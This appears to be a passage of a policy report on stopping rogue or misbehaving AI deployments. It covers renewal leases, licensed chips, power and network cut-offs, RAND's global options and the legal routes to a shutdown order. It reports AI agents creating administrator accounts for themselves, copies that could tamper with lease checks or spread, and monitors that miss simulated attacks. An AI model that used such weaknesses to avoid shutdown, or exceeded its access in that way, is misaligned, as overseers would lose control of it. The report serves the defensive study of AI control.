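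If billing records made the larger difference, providers should concentrate on checking customers and investigating unusual use. If the restoring software brought the program back even when responders had complete billing records, responders would have to prevent reinstallation as well as find machines quickly. About 40 trials in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 50% chance of the program returning from a 20% chance. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment as models improve, because results from software that restores itself clumsily would be weak evidence about a system that does it well.

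## Would systems that stop by default be more reliable?

Sality's bots are still running because nothing on the infected machines makes them stop when their controller disappears. In most AI deployments, each copy also runs by default until a stop command reaches it, so it keeps running if the command is lost.

Engineers can build an AI system that runs only while it keeps receiving permission. Trains have long used a similar mechanism, called a dead man's switch, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a control or stops responding to a warning. An AI deployment with such a switch could stop within minutes even if responders couldn't reach it. But it would also stop whenever permission failed to arrive for an innocent reason.

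### Stopping a machine that nobody can reach

A shutdown command may not reach a machine that has lost its connection, and resending it helps only if some messages get through. If no confirmation comes back, the operator can't tell whether the copy has stopped or is still running unobserved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the same argument about AI chips in unknown locations, whose holders can shield them from signals and keep them off the internet.

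In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) solved a similar problem for shared files. Computers in their system kept local copies of files from a central server. Before changing a file, the server needed approval from every computer relying on a copy of it, so one unreachable computer could block a change indefinitely. Gray and Cheriton gave each computer a lease, which let it rely on its copy for a limited time, such as ten seconds, unless it renewed the lease. If a computer didn't answer, the server waited for the lease to run out and then made the change.

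The same method works for permission to run a model. The operator controls a renewal service that keeps extending each copy's lease. To halt the copies, the operator stops extending the leases and waits for them to expire, without needing to contact the copies.

### How long the wait can be

Suppose a copy renews its lease just before the operator stops issuing renewals. The copy can then run for the full lease, L. If its clock runs slow by a fraction e, it runs for about e × L longer. It may also need some time, w, to finish the work it has started. The longest it can run is therefore

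T = L + (e × L) + w

With a 10-minute lease, a 1% clock error and one minute to finish, T = 10 + 0.1 + 1 = 11.1 minutes.

Allowing for a 1% clock error is generous, since a clock that bad would lose over 14 minutes a day. Gray and Cheriton point out that only some clock errors are dangerous. The copy runs too long if its clock is slow, but only stops early if its clock is fast. Network delays needn't lengthen the wait if the copy counts its lease from when it asked for the renewal rather than from when the answer arrived.

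The time to finish work could matter much more than the clock. If the software let an agent finish a six-hour task it was in the middle of, the agent could exceed the bound, so something has to cut the work off after a minute. Like the earlier stop times, the bound does not include jobs that the copies have started elsewhere.

### The price of false stops

If the renewal service is down for longer than the time left on a copy's lease, the copy stops even though nothing is wrong with it. If the outage lasts longer than a full lease, every copy stops.

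Frequent renewal helps a little, because a copy that renews its 10-minute lease every minute always has at least nine minutes left when an outage begins. For 400 copies, renewing this often produces fewer than seven requests a second, which is a trivial load.

Longer leases help more, but they delay real stops. Suppose the renewal service has four outages a year, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes. On average, 4 × e^(−L/30) outages a year then outlast a lease of L minutes, where e is now the constant 2.718.

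| Lease | Longest time to stop | Times a year that every copy stops by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11.1 minutes | 2.9 |
| 30 minutes | 31.3 minutes | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 61.6 minutes | 0.5 |
| 2 hours | 122.2 minutes | 0.07 |

If restarting takes 15 minutes, the 10-minute lease causes about two hours of downtime a year, which many customers could tolerate. The figures for long leases are probably too optimistic, because very long outages are more common than this distribution predicts. AWS's control-plane failure of 5 hours 40 minutes would have outlasted every lease in the table.

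An operator can also run several renewal services with different providers. Suppose there are three, each down 0.1% of the time (about nine hours a year), and a copy needs renewals from any two. If the three fail independently, copies lack permission to run for less than two minutes a year. A thief who controls only one service also can't keep the copies running. But a shared log-in system or a faulty update sent to all three would remove much of this protection.

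A false stop also does less damage if the copies pause with their weights still in memory, because they can resume in seconds. They should resume in batches so they don't overload the systems they depend on.

### Leases for the 400 copies

Suppose every copy in the hypothetical deployment has a 10-minute lease from the company, including the 40 that the licensee runs on provider C. As before, the company is ready to act 65 minutes after the first warning. It then sends the usual commands and stops all renewals. Any copy that the commands miss stops within 11.1 minutes.

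| With B's control plane down | Commands only | Commands and leases |
|---|---|---|
| 240 copies on A | 70 min | 70 min |
| 120 copies on B | 410 min | 76 min |
| 40 copies on C | 100 min | 76 min |
| Stop time | 6 h 50 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Running time after the warning | 1,167 copy-hours | 483 copy-hours |

The leases help most on C if the licensee would otherwise take days to respond, because the company doesn't have to reach anyone.

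However, if the company's renewal service fails for more than 10 minutes, the licensee's 40 copies also stop, even though its own machines are working and the fault is in another country. A licensee might accept that risk only in return for a longer lease or a role in running the renewal service.

Leases also help with record-keeping. Every copy must renew its lease, so the renewal log provides an up-to-date list of running copies. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July would have appeared on such a list. If a named person had needed to renew its lease each day, it would probably have stopped automatically, since nobody seems to have remembered it.

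### Who enforces the lease, and who renews it

These results assume that the layer enforcing the lease is outside the model's control. Gray and Cheriton assumed that their computers followed the rules, but a misbehaving AI system might not. In July, OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts for themselves. An agent with that much control over a machine could interfere with a lease check that runs there as an ordinary program. The check would be safer on a gateway at another provider, on a separate management processor in the server, or on the AI chip itself. For the copies on C, the check also has to be outside the licensee's control, unless the company trusts the licensee not to tamper with it.

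Leases solve the problem of delivering a stop, but somebody still has to notice that one is needed. If staff approved each 10-minute renewal by hand, they would do so 144 times a day and soon approve them without checking. If software renews leases automatically, a misbehaving copy gets renewed like any other.

The software could renew only when a monitor finds nothing wrong, but current monitors may miss too many problems to be relied on alone. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, against 40 simulated attacks. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in every trial. Newer monitors may do better. For research tests, it would be reasonable to also require one human approval a day.

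### Automated trading

Trading software can act faster than people can diagnose what has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because it couldn't quickly stop its own order system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, sets out the facts.

A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the day's new orders activated it. The system generated millions of orders from 212 small customer orders and made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, losing roughly $10 million a minute.

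Knight had no procedure for halting the system. Its staff searched for the fault while trading continued. Trying to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 emails about the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

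A lease alone wouldn't have saved Knight, because its servers were connected and an automatic service would have kept renewing it. A lease that was renewed only after a simple check might have saved the firm. The SEC notes that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed $2 million in about a second. Strictly enforcing that limit might have caused false stops on other days, since the account held shares from several sources.

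The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. European Union rules are more specific about stopping. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their waiting orders on every market they use. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. A companion regulation requires trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders, for example when the firm can't.

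The European kill function works only if somebody gives the command. Many exchanges also offer a stop by default, called cancel on disconnect, which withdraws a firm's waiting orders if its connection drops. Neither method reverses completed trades. Traders accept some false stops because an order that nobody can withdraw is often more dangerous than a missed trade. False stops are harder to accept for an AI service that a hospital is using.

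### Chips that need a licence

An operator's lease doesn't bind a thief who copies the weights and runs them with different software. Such copies would stop by default only if the hardware itself required permission to run them.

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a policy institute in Washington, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which describes an operating licence without which an AI chip wouldn't run. CNAS suggested starting with exported chips. The maker could update their built-in software to link the operating licence to the terms of the export licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar proposal from academic and industry researchers, in which a regulator would periodically renew a certificate held on an extra processor.

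Petrie has since worked out a version that would be harder to tamper with. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit would go through the same steps:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip.
2. The authoriser returns a licence for that number, signed with a secret key.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
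4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip can't work without.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of Nvidia's H100 chip, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

The allowance is measured in operations rather than minutes, so the earlier bound doesn't apply directly. A licence worth one day at full speed would last four days at a quarter of the speed. Spare licences also extend the time. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which proposes a simpler version in the chip's built-in software, suggests storing several so that chips don't stop unnecessarily. A chip with three unused one-day licences, plus the one in use, could run at full speed for up to four days after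 the authoriser stopped issuing them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds a milder option, in which a chip keeps running at reduced capacity after its licence expires.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. That length is sensible for stolen chips but slow for stopping a spreading AI system, which could multiply a thousandfold in three days at the rate used earlier. Chip licences would therefore work better as a backup to an operator's shorter leases than as a replacement for them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats chip licences mainly as a way to pause large training runs, where a delay of a few days matters less.

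Hijacked machines are a bigger gap, because a copy running secretly in an honest company's data centre would be using properly licensed chips, and the licence doesn't depend on which model is running. To stop the copy, the authoriser would have to find those chips first or stop many innocent users too. Scale is another limit, since Petrie's design aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, while 5,000 gigabytes of weights would fit on about 18 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each.

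Researchers disagree about how soon these controls could work. Petrie hoped the simpler version could be ready within a year, ideally as an update to chips already sold. Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into chips their lowest grade for readiness in 2025. Part of the disagreement is about who the controls need to stop, since a software update may be enough against a careless buyer but not against a government with a laboratory.

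### Congress has turned to tracking

The Chip Security Act, the main American chip bill, would help officials find chips but not switch them off. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. It advanced in March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Exporters would have to show where their chips are, using inspections, company declarations, location signals or similar methods.

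Even FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backed the bill, said one of its provisions would prevent interference with how chips work. The version that Huizenga (2026) offered for the annual defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, states more explicitly that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also exempts chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI deployments run.

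Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that the March version of the bill could also delay improved mechanisms until about four years after it becomes law. Negotiators expect to publish the defence bill's final text this month. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

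### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes any kill switch in the hardware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, explained this position in August 2025 after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure, help hackers, and make foreign customers lose trust in American technology. He cites the Clipper chip as evidence of the danger and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

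It also points out that Nvidia's processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. That is a good reason not to require licences for most chips, but a law could cover only chips sold for AI data centres, as Huizenga's amendment does.

Petrie's design partly addresses the worry about a single point of failure, because several independent parties would have to cooperate to issue a licence and different batches of chips would use different keys. The chip would hold no secret worth stealing. CNAS (2024) argues more generally that such mechanisms can be good or bad, and cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that blocks unauthorised software and helps deter theft. Nvidia replies that optional features under the user's control are different from a switch that somebody else holds. This distinction counts against licences issued by a government, which might also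 withhold them for political reasons, but not against an operator that puts leases on its own copies.

The objection about hackers is stronger for a dead man's switch than for an ordinary one. An attacker has to forge a command to misuse an ordinary switch, but only has to block the renewals to misuse a dead man's switch, perhaps by flooding the renewal service with traffic. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently. In response, Petrie proposes long licences, backup keys in several places and other ways to deliver licences, including by hand. These make a sudden worldwide stop much less likely, but they do so by making every deliberate stop slower.

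### What exists today

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool tracks chips without licensing them. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and lets customers prove where the chips are, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. In March, the industry's trade association had called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia staff privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review.

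Some of the parts needed for a chip licence are already in place. Nvidia's AI training chips contain secure cryptographic modules, according to a 2024 article on the CNAS website.

Clouds use leases widely, but rarely to stop things. Temporary credentials are the closest example. In Kubernetes, leases have nearly the opposite effect. Each machine keeps renewing a lease to show that it is working. If the renewals stop, Kubernetes treats the machine as failed and, usually after about five minutes, starts replacement copies of its programs elsewhere. The original copies may still be running on the unreachable machine, so a lost connection can leave more copies running than before.

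No leading AI developer appears to have announced that the copies of its models that serve customers need renewed permission to keep running. The closest is OpenAI's planned system, which would end a test when nobody answers an alert. The company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios.

### A trial of false stops

Before enforcing leases, an operator could measure how often they would interrupt customers' service. It would issue leases to every copy and record each gap between renewals. The operator could use the same log to assess any lease length, by counting how many gaps exceeded 10 minutes, 30 minutes or an hour.

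It would take a long time to get a firm answer from the log. If the renewal service fails, all 400 copies record the same outage, so it counts as one event, not 400. To be 95% confident that false stops of all 400 copies happen less than once a year, the operator would need three years without one. With three separate renewal services, the operator could gather the same evidence in one year if the services' failures were independent.

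The operator would then enforce leases on a randomly chosen 1% of copies, and later on 10%. The organisers would cut off renewals at unannounced times and check whether every copy in the group stopped within 11.1 minutes. They would also record how long the copies took to resume, how many customers' tasks failed, and how the other copies performed over the same period.

The operator should choose the pass mark before starting. For example, it could require that leases add no more than two hours of downtime a year, which is less than a quarter of what a service with 99.9% availability already has. If 10-minute leases failed and one-hour leases passed, reducing false stops enough to pass would add about 50 minutes to the time it takes to stop the system. If one-hour leases failed too, the operator could still use leases for research tests and for agents that can change other people's systems,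 where an unnecessary pause does less harm than a copy that nobody can stop.

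## Could cutting power or network links serve as a last resort?

A lease or a stop command works only if some hardware or software carries it out. But every copy needs electricity to run and a network connection to affect the outside world, so people often suggest cutting one or the other as a last resort. Staff inside a data centre can do this quickly. Officials who try to cut the grid supply from outside face legal constraints, and the building's own generators can keep the power on.

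### When officials would want a power cut

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful when a system is moderately dangerous, its developer can't shut it down, and officials can identify the hardware it runs on. In milder cases, somebody with ordinary access can stop the system. If civilisation were at stake, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

Their example is the hacking agent described earlier, which a mid-sized firm runs under licence in a shared data centre. The agent extracts money from its victims and disguises the payments as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. It also keeps creating credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. Cutting the power is attractive because it doesn't require that list.

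On cutting power, the white paper concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". It identifies five ways an order could fail, including trouble locating the agent's hardware, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the researchers consider the courts the realistic option and cutting power a weak last resort at best.

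According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the main problem is that electricity law wasn't written for cases where an industrial site urgently needs to be disconnected, or where a computing facility endangers people thousands of miles away.

Officials have mostly used their emergency powers over electricity to keep it flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump had the Department of Energy use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An order from October comes closer to disconnecting a data centre, because it lets a power distributor direct large customers onto backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

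PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, has a similar procedure. According to ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees grid reliability, PJM warned large customers on 2 July that they might have to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. PJM never took that step. Both measures take a data centre off the grid while leaving its computers running.

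### What happens when the grid supply stops

Electricity usually passes through several stages on its way to an AI model:

1. A grid connection brings power to the site.
2. A transfer switch chooses between the grid and the site's generators.
3. Batteries keep the servers running while the generators start.
4. Circuit breakers divide the supply among rooms and rows of racks.
5. The racks power the servers.

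Cutting the grid connection acts on the first stage of the power supply, and the next two stages are there to keep the servers running without interruption. Occam Edge explains in *Dark Gigawatts* that the batteries respond in under a second. This doesn't require a decision from anyone at the site.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost grid power and kept running on backup power. Grid records show three large switches to backup in Virginia. PJM puts the first two, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts each. The third, on 22 July 2026, was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM has experienced and nearly 4% of the demand on its grid that morning.

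The July event began at 7:56 a.m., when part of a high-voltage line came loose. The grid's protective equipment worked correctly, but data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to backup power. This sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, and about a minute later a second group of data centres, using about 1,100 megawatts, switched too. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's timeline and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. Dominion's findings say the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

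In July the data centres disconnected themselves from a grid that could still have supplied them. The event is therefore good evidence that backup power takes over automatically on a huge scale, but it doesn't show how long backup power lasts. After a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, the affected data centres used backup power for several days, according to the state's environmental agency, as cited in Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

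Data centres commonly store enough diesel for a day or two, and lorries can bring more. Suppose officials cut grid power to the building that holds the 40 copies on provider C, and its generators have 48 hours of fuel. Those copies could run for another 1,920 copy-hours (40 × 48). If each copy could also start new ones elsewhere at the earlier rate of 0.1 per hour, their number would grow about 120-fold before the generators stopped.

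Cutting grid power would have little effect on some new data centres. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge, an infrastructure risk firm, tracks 12 projects that use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Cutting their gas wouldn't necessarily stop them either. When a small off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July, it ran on diesel generators.

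If the company that runs the data centre cooperates, it can switch off the servers directly, without a grid cut. If it refuses, it can keep them running on its generators. Cutting the grid supply therefore adds little unless the backup fails or officials can also stop the fuel deliveries.

### Switching off from inside the building

Staff inside the building can cut the power at a point beyond the batteries and generators, so no backup can take over. They can switch off individual servers, open the breakers that feed one customer's racks, or shut down a whole room. Many data centres also have an emergency power-off button, intended mainly for fires and electrical accidents, that cuts power to a room's equipment, including power from the batteries. Some designers avoid these buttons because pressing one by mistake shuts down everything in the room.

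Switching off one customer's racks is usually the best choice. It works even if an agent has full control of its machines, and it spares the other customers. Staff should use the physical breakers if they suspect the agent has reached the building's control software. They also need an accurate record of which racks belong to which customer. If the customer rents virtual machines from a large cloud, those may share hardware with other customers or move between servers, so the provider would first have to trace the agent's copies.

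A copy that fills 18 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips uses roughly 35 kilowatts, so the 40 copies on C would use about 1.4 megawatts. If they ran in a 50-megawatt data centre, about 97% of the power lost by shutting down the whole site would have been serving something else.

A sudden power-off can also do lasting damage. In May 2017 a contractor disconnected the power at a British Airways data centre near Heathrow, and an uncontrolled reconnection damaged the equipment. The failure disrupted travel for about 75,000 passengers. A planned power-off would be safer, but staff should still restore power in stages.

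Responders should still set the desired number of copies to zero first if they can, because an orchestrator may otherwise replace the lost copies at another site. Cutting the power also erases the contents of the servers' memory, which investigators might have needed.

### Disconnecting a building from the network

Cutting a building's outside network links preserves the evidence in memory, which a power cut would erase. It also stops agents elsewhere that depend on a model inside the building, but copies of the system running inside can still damage files and machines on the building's internal network.

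Facebook's 2021 outage showed how fast a company can disconnect data centres when it owns the network. A shared data centre is harder to disconnect because its customers may each have their own connections. Responders would have to find the fibre links from every telephone and internet company, private links to clouds and other buildings, and any mobile or satellite connection kept for emergencies. They would then need each company to disable its link, or have to find the right cables and unplug them.

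If a building has ten links and responders have an independent 95% chance of cutting each one, they will cut all ten only about 60% of the time. Adding links makes a building harder to isolate for the same reason that it makes the building more reliable for customers.

The importance of a missed link depends on how much data the system has to send. Copying 5,000 gigabytes of weights over a 100-megabit mobile connection would take about four and a half days, so cutting the fast links would at least delay new copies. But sending a stolen password or an instruction to an agent elsewhere would take less than a second. A partial disconnection could therefore be useful against a model trying to copy itself out, but nearly useless against one that already has helpers outside.

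Network links, like power, are easier to cut from inside the data centre. The 40 copies on C may occupy only ten racks, and staff could unplug every cable leaving those racks without tracing the building's other links. Officials would need to compel the outside network companies mainly if the data-centre company refused to help or nobody could reach it.

### RAND's three global options

Neither approach would be much use against a system running in thousands of unknown buildings. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three extreme measures for that situation. Vermeer assumes that the system has spread around the world, or probably will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and excluded local measures such as cutting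 power to data centres.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer argues that this would make sense only if four things were true:

- The pulses would disable enough of the equipment the AI depends on. Nobody can be sure of this without trying it, and the buildings that house large computing facilities may shield them well.
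- The United States had enough suitable weapons. Covering the country itself with strong pulses might take 50 to 100 detonations, and a global effect would probably take hundreds.
- The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers wouldn't mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

The last two conditions seem especially hard to meet. Hospitals and water systems rely on the same grid as the data centres, and many data centres have better backup power. An AI system that recovered first would be in a stronger position than before.

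Shutting down the global internet would be less destructive but also very difficult. Responders could interfere with the systems that direct traffic or look up addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. Vermeer thinks this could slow a rogue AI's spread and coordination but wouldn't be fully effective, because the internet has too many alternative routes. It would also disrupt essential services and the tools people use to find copies. Copies on leases would stop when their renewals failed to arrive, but their owners would already have prepared for a shutdown.

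The third option is to attack the rogue system with specialised AI programs, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin" and "hunter/killer AI". This would be more targeted, but the programs are speculative and might themselves escape control. They would probably also have to enter strangers' computers, which raises the same legal problem as the uninstall commands in botnet takedowns.

In an analysis he describes as preliminary, Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends planning and international coordination before a crisis, and above all preventing one. This is reasonable, since a government that tried any of the three options would be taking an enormous risk for an uncertain benefit.

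### Which copies each measure could stop

The physical measures differ in which copies they can reach and how many other people they affect:

| Measure | Copies the operator runs or contracts for | Licensed and downloaded copies | Unauthorised copies | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off particular racks | Good backup if software controls fail | Good, if the data-centre company knows the racks and cooperates | Good once somebody finds the machines | Low |
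| Switch off a whole room or site | Works, but rarely necessary | Useful if nobody can identify the racks | Useful in an urgent case | High, including hospitals or banks that share the site |
| Cut the grid supply | Almost no use | Weak, because backup power takes over | Weak in data centres, better for home computers | High, and possibly felt across the local grid |
| Disconnect the site from the network | Useful for keeping evidence | Useful if responders find every link | Useful before the system spreads | High for a shared site |
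| RAND's global options | None | None that would justify the damage | Possible but unreliable | Extreme |

The grid limits how abruptly officials could cut off large data centres. The jump in voltage on the morning of 22 July pushed other data centres off the grid, although PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. Anyone disconnecting several large sites would therefore need to coordinate with the grid operator.

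New grid rules may help officials find the larger sites. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the American power grid, ordered a first set of reliability standards for data centres and similar users by 31 December. Draft rules described in Wharton's presentation would register the owners and operators of computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to high-voltage lines, which would give officials someone to call in an emergency. But one large copy uses less than a thousandth of the 50-megawatt threshold, so a small site could run dozens of copies without appearing on the register.

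Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. For a single building, much of this gap would be fairly cheap to fix. The data-centre company could keep an up-to-date map of racks, breakers and cables, and practise switching off one customer's machines without disrupting the others.

A system running in 20 data centres across five countries would be too widespread for the white paper's single-building response, but nowhere near dangerous enough to justify RAND's options. Responders would have to get all 20 buildings switched off at nearly the same time, before the remaining copies could replace those lost.

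## Can an order reach every provider and country in time?

Staff in those 20 buildings could switch off the right racks within minutes, but few would do so at the request of a stranger in another country. They would want a contract that allows it, a court order, or an instruction from their own government. A system spread over five countries may therefore keep running while lawyers work out who can give that instruction.

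Apart from the shutdown bills still before Congress, there are five legal routes. The times below come from unusually fast cases, so most orders would take longer.

| Route | Text relied on | Who may use it | Time in a fast case | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension under contract | The provider's terms, such as the AWS Customer Agreement | The provider | Just over a day (Parler, 2021) | One customer's machines at that provider, in any country |
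| Court order | Rule 65 of the federal civil rules in the US; national law elsewhere | A judge, when somebody asks | About a day (X in Brazil, 2024) | People and companies within the court's power |
| Export-control letter | Section 744.22(b) of the US export rules and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act | US Commerce Department | 4 h 38 min (Fable 5 on Anthropic's own service, 2026) | One named company, worldwide |
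| Regulator's order | For example, article 93 of the EU AI Act or article 58 of the EU's data protection law | The regulator | About a day (ChatGPT in Italy, 2023) | Companies serving the regulator's territory |
| Request to another state | Articles 29, 31 and 35 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Police, prosecutors and justice ministries | Hours to preserve data, but often many months for anything more | Whatever the other state's law allows |

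### A provider's own terms

A provider can usually act first because it needs no official's permission. AWS's standard agreement lets the company suspend an account as soon as it notifies the customer, if the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, or could expose AWS to liability.

AWS cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It gave notice on a Saturday evening and closed the account at the end of Sunday. Parler sued on Monday, and ten days later a federal judge declined to make AWS restore the service. The site returned on a different host after about five weeks. An AI licensee with its own copy of the weights could also switch hosts, and probably faster if it had prepared.

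A provider's decision to cut off a customer can take effect across borders that no court order would cross. On 22 July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the refiner four days earlier. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension.

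The other case was much slower. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services seven weeks later. By then, according to the newspaper, the unit had moved the data elsewhere. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and not the stored content, to respect the customer's privacy. A provider checking a report about a misbehaving AI agent would have the same difficulty investigating without reading the customer's content, and the report could alert whoever controls the agent in time for them to move it elsewhere.

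These terms protect the provider and don't oblige it to act when an outsider complains. Perez found no legal instrument that requires the firms sharing an AI deployment to cooperate in stopping it. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it makes the seller of a high-risk system sign written agreements with its suppliers about technical access and assistance. But those agreements cover compliance with the Act, which doesn't set out the firms' duties to each other in an emergency.

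### Court orders

A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the harm would happen before that side could be heard. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. To get a preliminary injunction, which can last longer, the applicant must show, among other things, that irreparable harm is likely. According to Perez, the Supreme Court has rejected a "possibility" of harm as too lenient a test.

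This test fits AI emergencies badly. In the earlier example of a $500 million halt that would prevent a $50 billion disaster, stopping was worthwhile once the chance of disaster reached 1%. A lawyer who told a judge that there was a 1% chance would probably lose.

Courts have stopped AI systems, though mostly in slower disputes. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's incident data, 28 were based on public law, such as constitutional or human rights claims, and 13 on private law. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

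Brazil also shows how fast a court can act when it has the power to command network companies. On Friday 30 August 2024, a Supreme Court justice ordered the suspension of the social network X, which had failed to appoint a legal representative in the country. Most Brazilians had lost access by the next day, although more than 20,000 internet companies had to carry out the order. The satellite company Starlink refused for several days before complying. Some users could reach X again in September after it changed how it routed its traffic. X's servers were outside Brazil and kept running for users elsewhere.

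### Was the June directive lawful?

The US government sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. The government didn't publish it, but Bloomberg did four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

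Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the department's two grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter went much further than those countries, covering people of every nationality except American citizens and permanent residents, a scope the law firm calls unprecedented.

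The legal argument is about what, if anything, Anthropic exports when it answers a foreigner's question. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they stay on the servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who handle the file, not ordinary users.
- **The answers.** An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. *Harvard Law Review* objects that the letter named the two models and didn't identify any answers or items.
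- **Access to the running model.** The letter treated access as an export, and this is the weakest of the three.

The department had previously taken the opposite view of access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Mayer Brown says companies have relied widely on these opinions. Under a 2016 rule, a foreigner's potential access to technology counts as a release only if it reveals the technology, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the code.

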